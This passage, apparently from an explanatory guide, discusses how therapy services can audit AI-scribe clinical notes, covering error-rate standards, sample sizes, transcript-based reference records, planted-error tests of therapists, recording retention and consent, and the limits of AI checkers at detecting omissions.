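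| Who judged, and how | Candidates upheld, of 1,295 | Notes flagged, of 115 | Errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) | 1.05 |
| Second model, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) | 2.00 |
| Full panel, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) | 1.17 |
| First model, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) | 8.90 |

The lenient review upheld all 134 errors the panel had identified and added 889 more. Fox and colleagues don't claim that either figure gives the true error rate, and there is no independent reference to check them against.

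This makes published error rates very hard to compare. The table reports errors in 28% or 55% of the same 115 notes, depending only on which model judged them. If two suppliers reported those figures, the second product would look about twice as bad even if both were equally accurate. The choice of standard can also change how products rank. The share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst of the three scribes as for the best under the panel's standard, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, and two of the products swapped places.

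Results in suppliers' own studies also depend on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which the share flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported by the conversation. Another supplier reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted omissions as defects only if they were major or critical.

According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England requires organisations to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but no regulator they looked at provides a standard for measuring it. A service should therefore ask for the reviewers' instructions along with the rate. To compare two scribes fairly, it needs the same reviewers to apply the same instructions to notes of the same recordings.

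In its own audit, the service could ask reviewers, for each suspected error, whether a colleague could reasonably defend the note as written and whether they themselves would want it changed before signing. It could then use the answers to report a strict rate and a lenient rate. If the strict rate was 20% in spring and 30% in autumn, both figures would at least use the same definition of an error.

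### Choosing the notes

The service might take six sessions from each therapist, or 120 altogether, ideally with 120 different clients. It should choose the sessions at random, because therapists who picked their own might send the notes they had checked most carefully. Therapists shouldn't know which sessions it chose until they have signed the notes. Notes without errors stay in the total.

A service may want to audit extra sessions that involve suicide or abuse, but it then has to weight the results by each group's share of all sessions. Suppose such sessions make up 10% of the total, and the auditors check 60 of them and 60 others. They find errors in 30 notes from the first group and 12 from the second. The raw error rate is 42 in 120, or 35%, but the weighted estimate for the whole service is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%.

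The number of notes limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose the auditors check 60 signed notes and find no serious errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5%, the usual cut-off, gives the highest rate that the clean sample doesn't rule out:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

Dividing three by the number of notes gives a quick approximation. At a rate of 5%, a therapist with Ruth's caseload would have about one note a week with a serious error.

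| Notes checked, with no serious error found | Highest rate not ruled out | Hours of fifty-minute recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 25 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 50 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 125 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 250 |

If drafts contain serious errors at Davis's rate and clinicians catch a third of them, 35 of every 1,000 signed notes would contain a serious error. An audit of 60 signed notes would still find no serious errors about one time in eight.

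When the auditors do find errors, the estimated error rate is also imprecise. The panel flagged 27.8% of the 115 notes, with a 95% confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%. Fox and colleagues conclude that a sample of that size gives a rough estimate of a product's error rate but can't distinguish two products whose rates are ten percentage points apart. The service would need about 320 notes to estimate a rate of about 30% to within five points. Comparing groups of clients, or drafts from before and after an update, requires the larger samples calculated earlier.

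A small sample can also be unrepresentative. In a pilot, Fox and colleagues checked 15 omissions that their panel had rejected and found that none had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. In a later sample of 40, ten had been rejected for that reason. If the true share was a quarter, a pilot of 15 would find none about one time in 75, so the two samples probably differed in some other way as well.

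### Building the reference record

In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues decided against using clinician-written notes as the answer key because all 98 that they checked contained discrepancies. On their severity scale, 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies in the British notes and 143 of the 703 in the American notes were critical. An AI model made these judgements under a strict standard, and the British notes were brief by design, so the exact counts deserve caution. But even after the researchers had the notes repaired, 17 of the 98 failed the strictest check.

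Errors in an answer key distort the audit in two ways. Suppose the key is Ruth's own note of Tom's session, and she forgot to mention the missed sertraline. If the AI draft mentioned it, the auditor would mark a correct line as an invention. If the draft also left it out, the auditor would miss the omission.

Fox and colleagues built their answer key from the transcript instead. An AI model that hadn't seen any note listed the facts a complete note should contain, one per line, each with a supporting quotation of at most 25 words. Three further AI checks looked for unsupported facts, trivial or missing items, and anything that must have come from elsewhere. An entry for Tom might read "No suicidal thoughts since April", supported by "Once, in April. Not since."

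The researchers tested the method on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had lists of the facts. It recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts and found 13 core facts that people had left out, mostly safety advice and symptoms the patient had denied.

But the AI-generated lists averaged 42 required facts, compared with 24 in the lists people wrote. A longer list makes the same note look worse. A note that included 22 of 24 listed facts would score 92%, but if it included 28 of 42, it would score only 67%. Fox and colleagues dealt with this by separating core facts from background, which cut the average to between 25 and 33, depending on the set of consultations. A therapy service should do the same, and decide before it starts that, for example, missed medication is core and the foreman's exact words are background.

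The method also performed poorly on real speech. On the British recordings, 19 of the 57 lists failed the checks at first, partly because the model had turned garbled audio into definite facts. Four still failed after corrections. Human auditors should therefore listen to the recording and not rely on the transcript alone. If the note records something the therapist saw, such as Tom's wince, auditors should mark it as unverifiable instead of wrong.

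### Comparing the draft and the signed note

A service can measure how well the software works by auditing drafts, but it has to audit signed notes to measure what enters the record. To get a catch rate, it has to do both and follow each error from the draft to the signed note. Guo and colleagues compared drafts with final versions from a hospital system, and a service that saves both can make the same comparison. Some products may delete the draft or the data behind it at sign-off, so the service has to check for this before planning the audit.

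Suppose the auditors find 120 errors in the 120 drafts. The figures in this table are invented.

| Severity | Errors in drafts | Corrected before signing | Catch rate | New errors in signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 6 | 4 | 67% | 1 |
| Supporting | 54 | 20 | 37% | 3 |
| Peripheral | 60 | 16 | 27% | 2 |
| All | 120 | 40 | 33% | 6 |

The signed notes contain 86 errors, 80 that the therapists left in and six that they added. The therapists caught 40 of the 120 errors in the drafts, or 33%, but comparing only the totals would suggest that review removed 28%. The added errors also matter in their own right. For example, a therapist might correct an error about the brother's drinking and accidentally delete a true sentence about Tom's sleep.

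The severity grades in the table come from the written rubric that Fox and colleagues used. Its questions go in order:

1. Would the next clinician plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safeguard or create a later risk? If so, it is also critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the record in some other way? If so, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise, it is peripheral.

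A reviewer who cannot decide between two grades chooses the lower one. Leaving Tom's suicidal thoughts undated would be graded critical, and the missed sertraline probably would be too, because either error could change what the next clinician does. Putting the foreman first is harder to grade. It would be supporting if a colleague would soon discover the grief, and critical if the colleague would treat the wrong problem. The rubric was written for medical notes, so a therapy service should add its own examples before the audit.

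Two clinicians used the rubric to grade 32 errors from the scribe audit. Their grades matched the AI-assigned grades for 25 errors and never differed by more than one grade. One clinician tended to grade higher than the AI and the other lower, so a service should have two people grade some of the same errors and report how often they agree.

The people checking reported errors can also be too agreeable, which may be why the two clinicians in the scribe audit accepted nearly everything they were shown. The service could test for this by mixing in false reports, such as a claim that the note omits the missed doses when it plainly includes them. A reviewer who accepts many of these isn't checking closely enough.

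Omissions take the longest to check. The second clinician spent 44 minutes checking 16 suspected errors, with a median of two minutes each, but a missing diagnosis took almost 14 minutes because she had to read the whole transcript. Just listening to 120 therapy sessions would take 100 hours.

The report should give the share of drafts and of signed notes with at least one error, the catch rate at each severity, and the number of new errors, along with the standard used and the confidence intervals. The 67% catch rate for critical errors is based on only six errors, so its interval runs from about 30% to 90%. The report should also list anything the auditors didn't look for, such as biased language.

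### How clinicians' own notes compare

An error rate for AI-generated notes doesn't show whether therapists would write better notes themselves. The largest direct comparison of AI and clinician notes comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave audio recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes in ten areas, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, without knowing who or what had written them.

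The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The largest gap was about 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). NEJM Clinician reports that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The AI scribes had particular trouble with noise and masks, according to The Hospitalist. A therapist who works by video from a quiet room might see a smaller gap.

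The evidence is mixed. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI-generated notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes of the same appointments averaged 34.6. The AI-generated notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. The study compared only 18 pairs of notes, so it is much weaker evidence than the Veterans study. But its clinicians' notes represented the clinic's current practice, whereas the clinicians in the Veterans study wrote from recordings, with no patient to attend to, and may have written better notes than they would on a busy day.

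Experts also wrote notes from recordings for *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), the scribe vendor's study mentioned earlier. Even under those favourable conditions, reviewers judged that a fifth of the experts' notes contained something invented, though the share was higher for the AI-generated notes.

All three studies used versions of the same rating scale, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument. Fox and colleagues cite research in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice, and the two sets of scores barely correlated (0.07). In the Veterans study, six people rated each note, which averages out some of the disagreement, and the direction of the result was consistent. The study is good evidence that an unreviewed AI draft is worse than a note that a clinician takes time to write. It doesn't establish that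 a draft is still worse after a clinician corrects it, because nobody reviewed the drafts before the raters scored them.

A therapy service could test that itself. It would withhold the AI draft for randomly chosen sessions and have the therapist write those notes unaided. Auditors would then compare both the unaided notes and the signed AI-assisted notes with recordings, using the same standard. If 25% of the unaided notes and 30% of the signed AI-assisted notes had an error, the AI scribe's effect would be five percentage points, a much smaller problem than the 30% alone suggests. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take well over a thousand notes of each kind, but a large gap would take fewer.

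### Planting errors to test reviewers

An audit of 120 notes would probably find only about six drafts with a serious error, too few to measure how well therapists catch such errors. The service can create more cases by planting errors in drafts, as in the simulation with drafted replies to patients' messages. Each therapist could hold a few sessions with an actor who follows a script, then review the drafts at their normal speed.

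The organisers first correct each AI-generated draft against the script, then remove or alter one fact, as in the sertraline test suggested earlier. They leave some of the corrected drafts as they are to see how often therapists wrongly change something that was already right.

Removing a fact completely from a note is difficult. Fox and colleagues built notes like these to test AI checkers and found that 574 of 1,791 facts (32%) appeared in more than one place. Of their 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed verification, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. A second person should therefore search each altered draft for the removed fact before a therapist sees it.

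The test also needs many different errors. If 20 therapists each review six drafts and half the drafts have an error, the test produces 60 results. Those results are far more informative if they come from 20 or 30 different errors than from three, because one of the three might be unusually easy to spot. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the therapists fix, reported separately for false statements and omissions. It may be higher than in normal work, since therapists who know they're being tested may read more carefully.

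Planted errors must never reach a real client's record. If someone added "no suicidal thoughts" to a real draft to see whether Ruth noticed, and she signed it, the test itself could put the client at risk. These precautions would keep the two apart:

- Use invented clients, and a training system with no connection to the live records.
- Block printing, copying and sending from that system.
- Keep a numbered list of planted errors, with one person responsible for it.
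- Show therapists every planted error afterward, then delete all versions of the notes and check the deletions against the list.

Planting errors in notes of acted sessions is safer than planting them in copies of real clients' notes. Even if the therapist has already signed the original note, they could remember a false detail from the copy and bring it into the client's next session.

### Keeping recordings of therapy

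An audit is possible only if somebody keeps the recordings, and many services delete them quickly. NHS England advises that organisations should typically delete recordings and transcripts once someone has verified the summary, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*. Organisations can keep them longer if they have a clear justification, such as monitoring how well the tool works. In October 2023, the Permanente Medical Group in the United States gave 10,000 physicians and staff access to a scribe that kept no audio, according to a summary posted by Ethical Psychology (2025). Without a recording, nobody can later check a disputed note against the conversation.

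Therapy services have strong reasons to delete recordings. A recording of Tom's session contains everything Ruth deliberately left out of his progress note, including his brother's drinking, in Tom's own voice. It could leak, a court might order the service to hand it over, and Tom might say less if he thought a stranger would listen. But keeping no recordings is also a serious problem for a large service, which would have no independent way to discover that its therapists were signing notes with missing risk information.

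A reasonable compromise is to keep a few recordings for a short time. The software could select the audit sessions at random and delete the rest of the recordings at sign-off. The service would then hold 120 recordings for perhaps a month, until the auditors had finished. If it instead kept every recording for two weeks, it would hold about 1,000 at a time. Auditors could work on the service's own computers and keep only the list of errors afterward. Using an outside company's AI model for the checking would send transcripts outside the service, which calls for a data protection agreement. The service can replace names with false ones first, as long as it makes the same replacements in the transcript and both versions of the note. If it blanked the names out, auditors couldn't tell whether the draft had confused one person with another.

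The service should ask each client for permission to let an auditor hear the session. In England, clinicians can rely on implied consent to use a scribe, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). But a client who accepts that software will draft the note hasn't obviously agreed to an audit of the recording. Clients should be able to refuse without affecting their care, and to change their minds later.

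Refusals can bias the result. Suppose 70% of clients agree, and 25% of their notes contain an error. If 40% of the other clients' notes contain one, perhaps because those clients talk about more sensitive and complicated things, the true rate for the service is 29.5%. The auditors can't measure that difference, but they can report how many clients refused.

Ruth can run a smaller audit without letting anyone else hear her clients. If her scribe keeps the audio for a few days and the client agrees, she can listen to one session a week, write down the important facts, and only then open the draft and her signed note. She may be too forgiving of her own work, and 45 sessions a year are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. But if three of the first ten signed notes are missing something about medication, she has a good reason to add a medication line to her template.

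## Checks that can be added to the clinician's reading

An audit measures errors after therapists have signed the notes. A therapist can catch some of these errors sooner by adding another check to her own reading. She can follow links from the draft to the transcript, check the draft with a second AI model, list the session's main points before opening the draft, or ask the client or a colleague to read the note.

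### Links from the note to the transcript

Software can link each sentence in a draft to the part of the transcript that supports it. In Tom's original draft, a link from "Drinks a bottle of wine most nights" would take Ruth to where Tom talked about his brother. "Calm and cooperative throughout" would have no real source, so she would have reason to question it. The link from "daily thought record" would be less helpful, because it would lead to Ruth suggesting the exercise, and she would have to read on to see that she then dropped it.

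Links don't reveal that the draft omits sertraline, because there is no sentence about it to click on. They don't help with emphasis either, since the sentences about the foreman and about Tom's mother would both have good sources.

The software could also highlight parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use. But a good note leaves out most of a session, so most of the transcript would be highlighted. The software in *CARE* highlights only sentences that a model classifies as both important and missing from the note. In clinic conversations averaging 52 sentences, it highlighted about 15 (29%), and in one set of long hospital records it highlighted 62%. If Tom's session has 600 sentences, Ruth would have roughly 175 to 370 to read at those rates.

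Each ordinary link takes only a few seconds to follow, but the service has to keep the transcript at least until the clinician signs off on the note. The case for these links rests mostly on common sense, since nobody seems to have tested whether they help clinicians catch more errors.

### Why a second model misses omissions

A service can also have a second AI model check the draft against the transcript for mistakes. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of medical notes. One note in each pair had passed checks against a list of facts from the transcript, and the other was the same note with a single known error. The researchers removed a fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. The main results use 495 of the pairs.

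They compared eight checker designs, which covered every combination of three choices:

- The model checked only whether the note's contents were true, or also whether anything important was missing.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers asked it once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

The main measure, paired discrimination, shows how well a checker can tell the flawed note from the good one:

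paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

A coin flip would score 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best design on omissions gave the incomplete note a lower score in 43% of pairs and tied in another 41%, which comes to about 0.63 when each tie counts as half.

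A real service has only one version of each note, so it can't compare scores within a pair. It needs a rule for flagging single notes, which can be judged by the share of incomplete notes it flags and the share of complete notes it flags by mistake (false alarms). The design that did best on the paired measure flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, so a flag was very weak evidence of an omission. Two other designs flagged more than 40% of the incomplete notes, but also about a third of the complete ones.

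Changing the instructions helped only a little. Fox and colleagues' own company uses a checker whose instructions stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line didn't improve detection of omissions. Adding an instruction to report important omissions increased detection from 13% to 26%, but the checker also gave false alarms on 12% of complete notes. A model from another company did better on single notes, with about 20% detection and 2% false alarms, though it too was far better at spotting false statements than omissions. These figures will probably be out of date soon, but the gap between detecting false statements and detecting omissions may last longer.

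Fox and colleagues' explanation for the gap is similar to the explanation for the limits of links. The model can check a false statement by looking for a matching passage in the transcript, but when the note omits something, there is no sentence to check.

### Listing the facts first

The solution that worked was to replace one open question with many specific ones. "Is anything missing from this note?" becomes "Does this note record that Tom missed three doses of sertraline?" Fox and colleagues built a fact-by-fact checker on this principle:

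1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 for each note.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A checker looks for each fact in the note, and the software looks again for any fact that seems to be absent.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

To find out how much the list alone helped, the researchers gave it to an ordinary checker but asked for one overall score. The checker's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the fact-by-fact checker, which gave a separate verdict on each item, reached 0.79. The list therefore accounted for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement, and checking the items one by one accounted for the rest.

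The fourth step flags a note if any critical fact is missing. In one test, this rule detected 20.6% of incomplete notes, while flagging notes that covered too small a share of the facts detected 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. The second rule detected fewer because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes a note's coverage, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

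The other successful method used a prompt that a program had repeatedly rewritten in response to the checker's mistakes. The final prompt also had the model list the facts and then check each one, but within a single request. This checker worked well only when the model was allowed plenty of reasoning before it answered. It flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

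| | Fact-by-fact checker | Single-prompt checker |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged, of 293 | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged, of 151 | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged by mistake, of 112 | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Listed cost per note | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| What the clinician sees | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The false-alarm rates come from just three and seven notes, so the true rates could be quite different. The fact-by-fact checker's flags are more useful, since clinicians can act on "check the clindamycin allergy" much faster than on a score of 9. But it is poor at detecting false statements (0.66 on the paired measure, compared with 0.98 for the single-prompt checker), so clinicians would need to use it with another tool.

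The test may favour the fact-by-fact checker, because the researchers also built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts. They respond that a much cruder checker, with different instructions and its own fact lists, scored about as well on the paired measure. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact checker and the best ordinary design disagreed. The physician didn't know which checker had produced which result, and agreed with the fact-by-fact checker every time. But that physician was a co-author, and nobody outside the team has made the same comparison.

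### The omission that both checkers miss

Both methods usually miss an omission when the note leaves out the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. Suppose a longer version of Tom's note omits the missed doses from "Medication", where they belong, but the plan still mentions "the sertraline he missed". A checker searching for the missed doses finds them in the plan and passes the note. Of 57 notes with this kind of omission, the fact-by-fact checker flagged none and the single-prompt checker flagged four.

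A therapist's five-line note that leaves a problem out of one section but mentions it in another probably isn't incomplete, because anyone who opens it will read the whole thing. In a long medical record, though, a doctor might look only under "Medication" and miss the problem. Fox and colleagues found that the remaining mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases. They suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this. They also found no published figures on how often human readers notice this kind of omission.

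### The checkers on 1,000 notes

Suppose again that 180 of 1,000 drafts have an omission. The first two rows of the table use the benchmark rates. The other rows use rates from another test, on 261 notes that real scribes produced for the audit.

| Checker and source of its rates | Omissions flagged, of 180 | Omissions missed | False alarms, of 820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact, benchmark | 44 | 136 | 22 |
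| Single-prompt, benchmark | 66 | 114 | 51 |
| Fact-by-fact, real scribe notes | 93 | 87 | 184 |
| Single-prompt, real scribe notes | 153 | 27 | 362 |
| Single-prompt, real scribe notes, flagging only scores below 8 | 58 | 122 | 43 |

At the benchmark rates, about two-thirds of the fact-by-fact checker's flags are right, compared with a little over half of the single-prompt checker's. A pass from the single-prompt checker only lowers the chance that a draft has an omission from 18% to about 13%, and a pass from the fact-by-fact checker lowers it to between 14% and 15%. Ruth should therefore finish her own reading before she looks at the result, because seeing a pass first could make her less careful.

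On the real notes, both checkers detected far more omissions but also raised many more false alarms. The benchmark's good notes were written to be complete, whereas real notes leave out many facts, some of them properly. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be real omissions that the audit missed. Still, a therapist with Ruth's caseload would get about nine false alarms a week from the single-prompt checker, and she might soon stop reading them. Flagging only scores below 8 cuts this to about one a week. The researchers tested that cut-off on the same notes they used to choose it, so it may do worse on other notes.

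If Ruth catches a third of the 180 omissions, 120 remain. The single-prompt checker, at its benchmark rate, would flag 44 of those, leaving 76. This assumes that the checker finds the omissions Ruth misses as easily as any others. If both tend to catch the same obvious omissions, the checker would flag fewer than 44.

None of the notes came from therapy, and the checker can't recover anything that the transcript lacks.

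### Whether listing first helps a therapist

Ruth did something similar by hand when she wrote her private notes before opening Tom's draft, then compared the two. However, Fox and colleagues measured the gain from listing facts in AI models, so their result doesn't show that therapists who make a list catch more omissions.

The nearest test with clinicians is in *CARE*, where three clinicians found 50.4% of omissions unaided. In some of the 75 reviews, software highlighted sentences that might be missing from the summary. With the highlights, coverage of omissions rose to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% appears to include omissions that the software highlighted and the clinicians didn't identify themselves. The share they identified rose only to 60.3%, and with so few clinicians that increase could easily be chance. The study also gave the clinicians a list made by software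 instead of asking them to write their own.

Listing may help people less than it helps models, because it fixed the models' particular weakness with omissions, which the physicians in the small planted-error study didn't seem to share. But a therapist works from memory, and a list made right after the session records what she remembers before the draft can influence her memory.

In the results with models, most of the improvement came from checking each item separately. This suggests that Ruth should search the draft for each point on her list and tick it off when she finds it. Just reading the draft with the list in mind may achieve much less.

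The list mainly helps the therapist catch omissions, though she can't list what she has already forgotten. It can also help with emphasis. Ruth, for example, could see from "Mum, voicemail" at the top of her notes what should come first. At two minutes a session, 25 lists take 50 minutes a week, which uses up some of the time the scribe saves. They are probably still worth it for a therapist who works alone, and they require no software or recording. If 25 lists are too many, she can start with sessions that involve risk or medication.

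### What clients notice

Clients who read the notes can catch false statements about their lives, and sometimes omissions and misleading emphasis. Tom, for example, was in the session and knows who drinks the wine, so he could catch a note that got this wrong.

The largest study of patients reading their own notes comes from general medicine. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients of three American health systems in 2017, before AI scribes were in common use. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) thought they had found a mistake. About two in five of those patients considered the mistake serious.

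Some of their examples could have come from therapy. A patient who had been sober for six years found a record describing them as a social drinker. Another discovered that someone had added up a depression questionnaire wrongly, which made severe depression look mild. A third complained that the note left out the very low blood pressure they had discussed with the clinician, an omission no one could have found from the note alone.

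The 21.1% is a share of readers, not of notes. It was 9.9% among patients who had read one note and 27.0% among those who had read at least four. Only about a fifth of the invited patients answered the survey, and nobody checked the mistakes they reported, some of which may have been disagreements with the doctor. In a smaller survey, *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) found errors. Neither study established how many errors the records contained, so the share that patients caught is unknown.

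Therapy clients get less chance than other patients to check their notes. By 2020 more than 50 million Americans could read their clinical records, but far fewer could read their mental health notes, according to *Let's Talk About Your Note*. Clinicians interviewed for *A Qualitative Analysis of How Online Access to Mental Health Notes Is Changing Clinician Perceptions* worried that clients would lose trust if they read impressions the clinician had never shared with them. Psychotherapy students surveyed in *Open notes in psychotherapy* feared that notes might confuse or offend clients.

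In practice, the problems have been milder than feared. In *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)*, 54% of the staff who answered said that none of their patients had been offended by reading their notes, and another 39% said that one to three had. About one in seven said appointments took significantly longer. Patients seem to like having access. The review *Sharing Clinical Notes and Electronic Health Records* cites a study in which 108 of 115 participants thought being able to read therapy notes online was a good idea.

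Therapists may also write differently for a client who will read the note. *Open Notes in Mental Health*, another review, reports that many trainees in a Swiss survey expected client access to constrain their writing. If Ruth softened a sentence about suicide to avoid upsetting Tom, his access would have made the note worse. Tom might also want her to remove something true but embarrassing, such as the missed doses.

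Ruth can get part of the benefit without showing Tom the note. Kuhn advises clinicians to say important findings and plans aloud, and to state any correction explicitly, so that the scribe can pick them up. At the end of the session, Ruth could tell Tom that she will note the three missed tablets, the suicidal thought in April with none since, the plan to play the voicemail with his sister, and the decision to drop the thought record. Tom can correct her immediately, and each point reaches the scribe a second time. No one has tested whether this reduces errors, but it takes about a minute, and many therapists already end a session with a summary.

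### A colleague or supervisor

A colleague who wasn't in the session can catch only the errors that show in the note, but he can judge its emphasis well because he knows only what the note conveys. Ruth could give Daniel a note without introduction and ask what the client's main problem is and what he would do next. If he reads Tom's original draft and suggests a session on work stress and alcohol, she knows the note is misleading.

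It makes sense for Ruth to describe the session to her supervisor before he reads the note and looks for differences. If she mentions the sertraline, he can notice that it is missing from the note. A supervisor who has discussed Tom with her since April should also be surprised to read "continues treatment for work stress" in July, so this check can detect cumulative drift too.

Direct evidence on either arrangement is lacking, but studies of software show how often clinicians agree about omissions. For *CARE*, two clinicians marked omissions in AI-generated summaries. Their agreement on clinic conversations was an F1 score of 0.72, so if each had marked 100 sentences, they would have had 72 in common. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful.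 Daniel might therefore point out omissions Ruth had overlooked, but he would also ask her to add things she had good reason to leave out.

At five minutes a note, a colleague would need about two hours a week to read all of Ruth's notes. Few services could spare that much time for every therapist. The colleague could instead read only the notes that mention suicide, abuse or a change in medication, plus a few chosen at random. The random selection is included because a note that left out the session's only mention of suicide would never be selected for risk.
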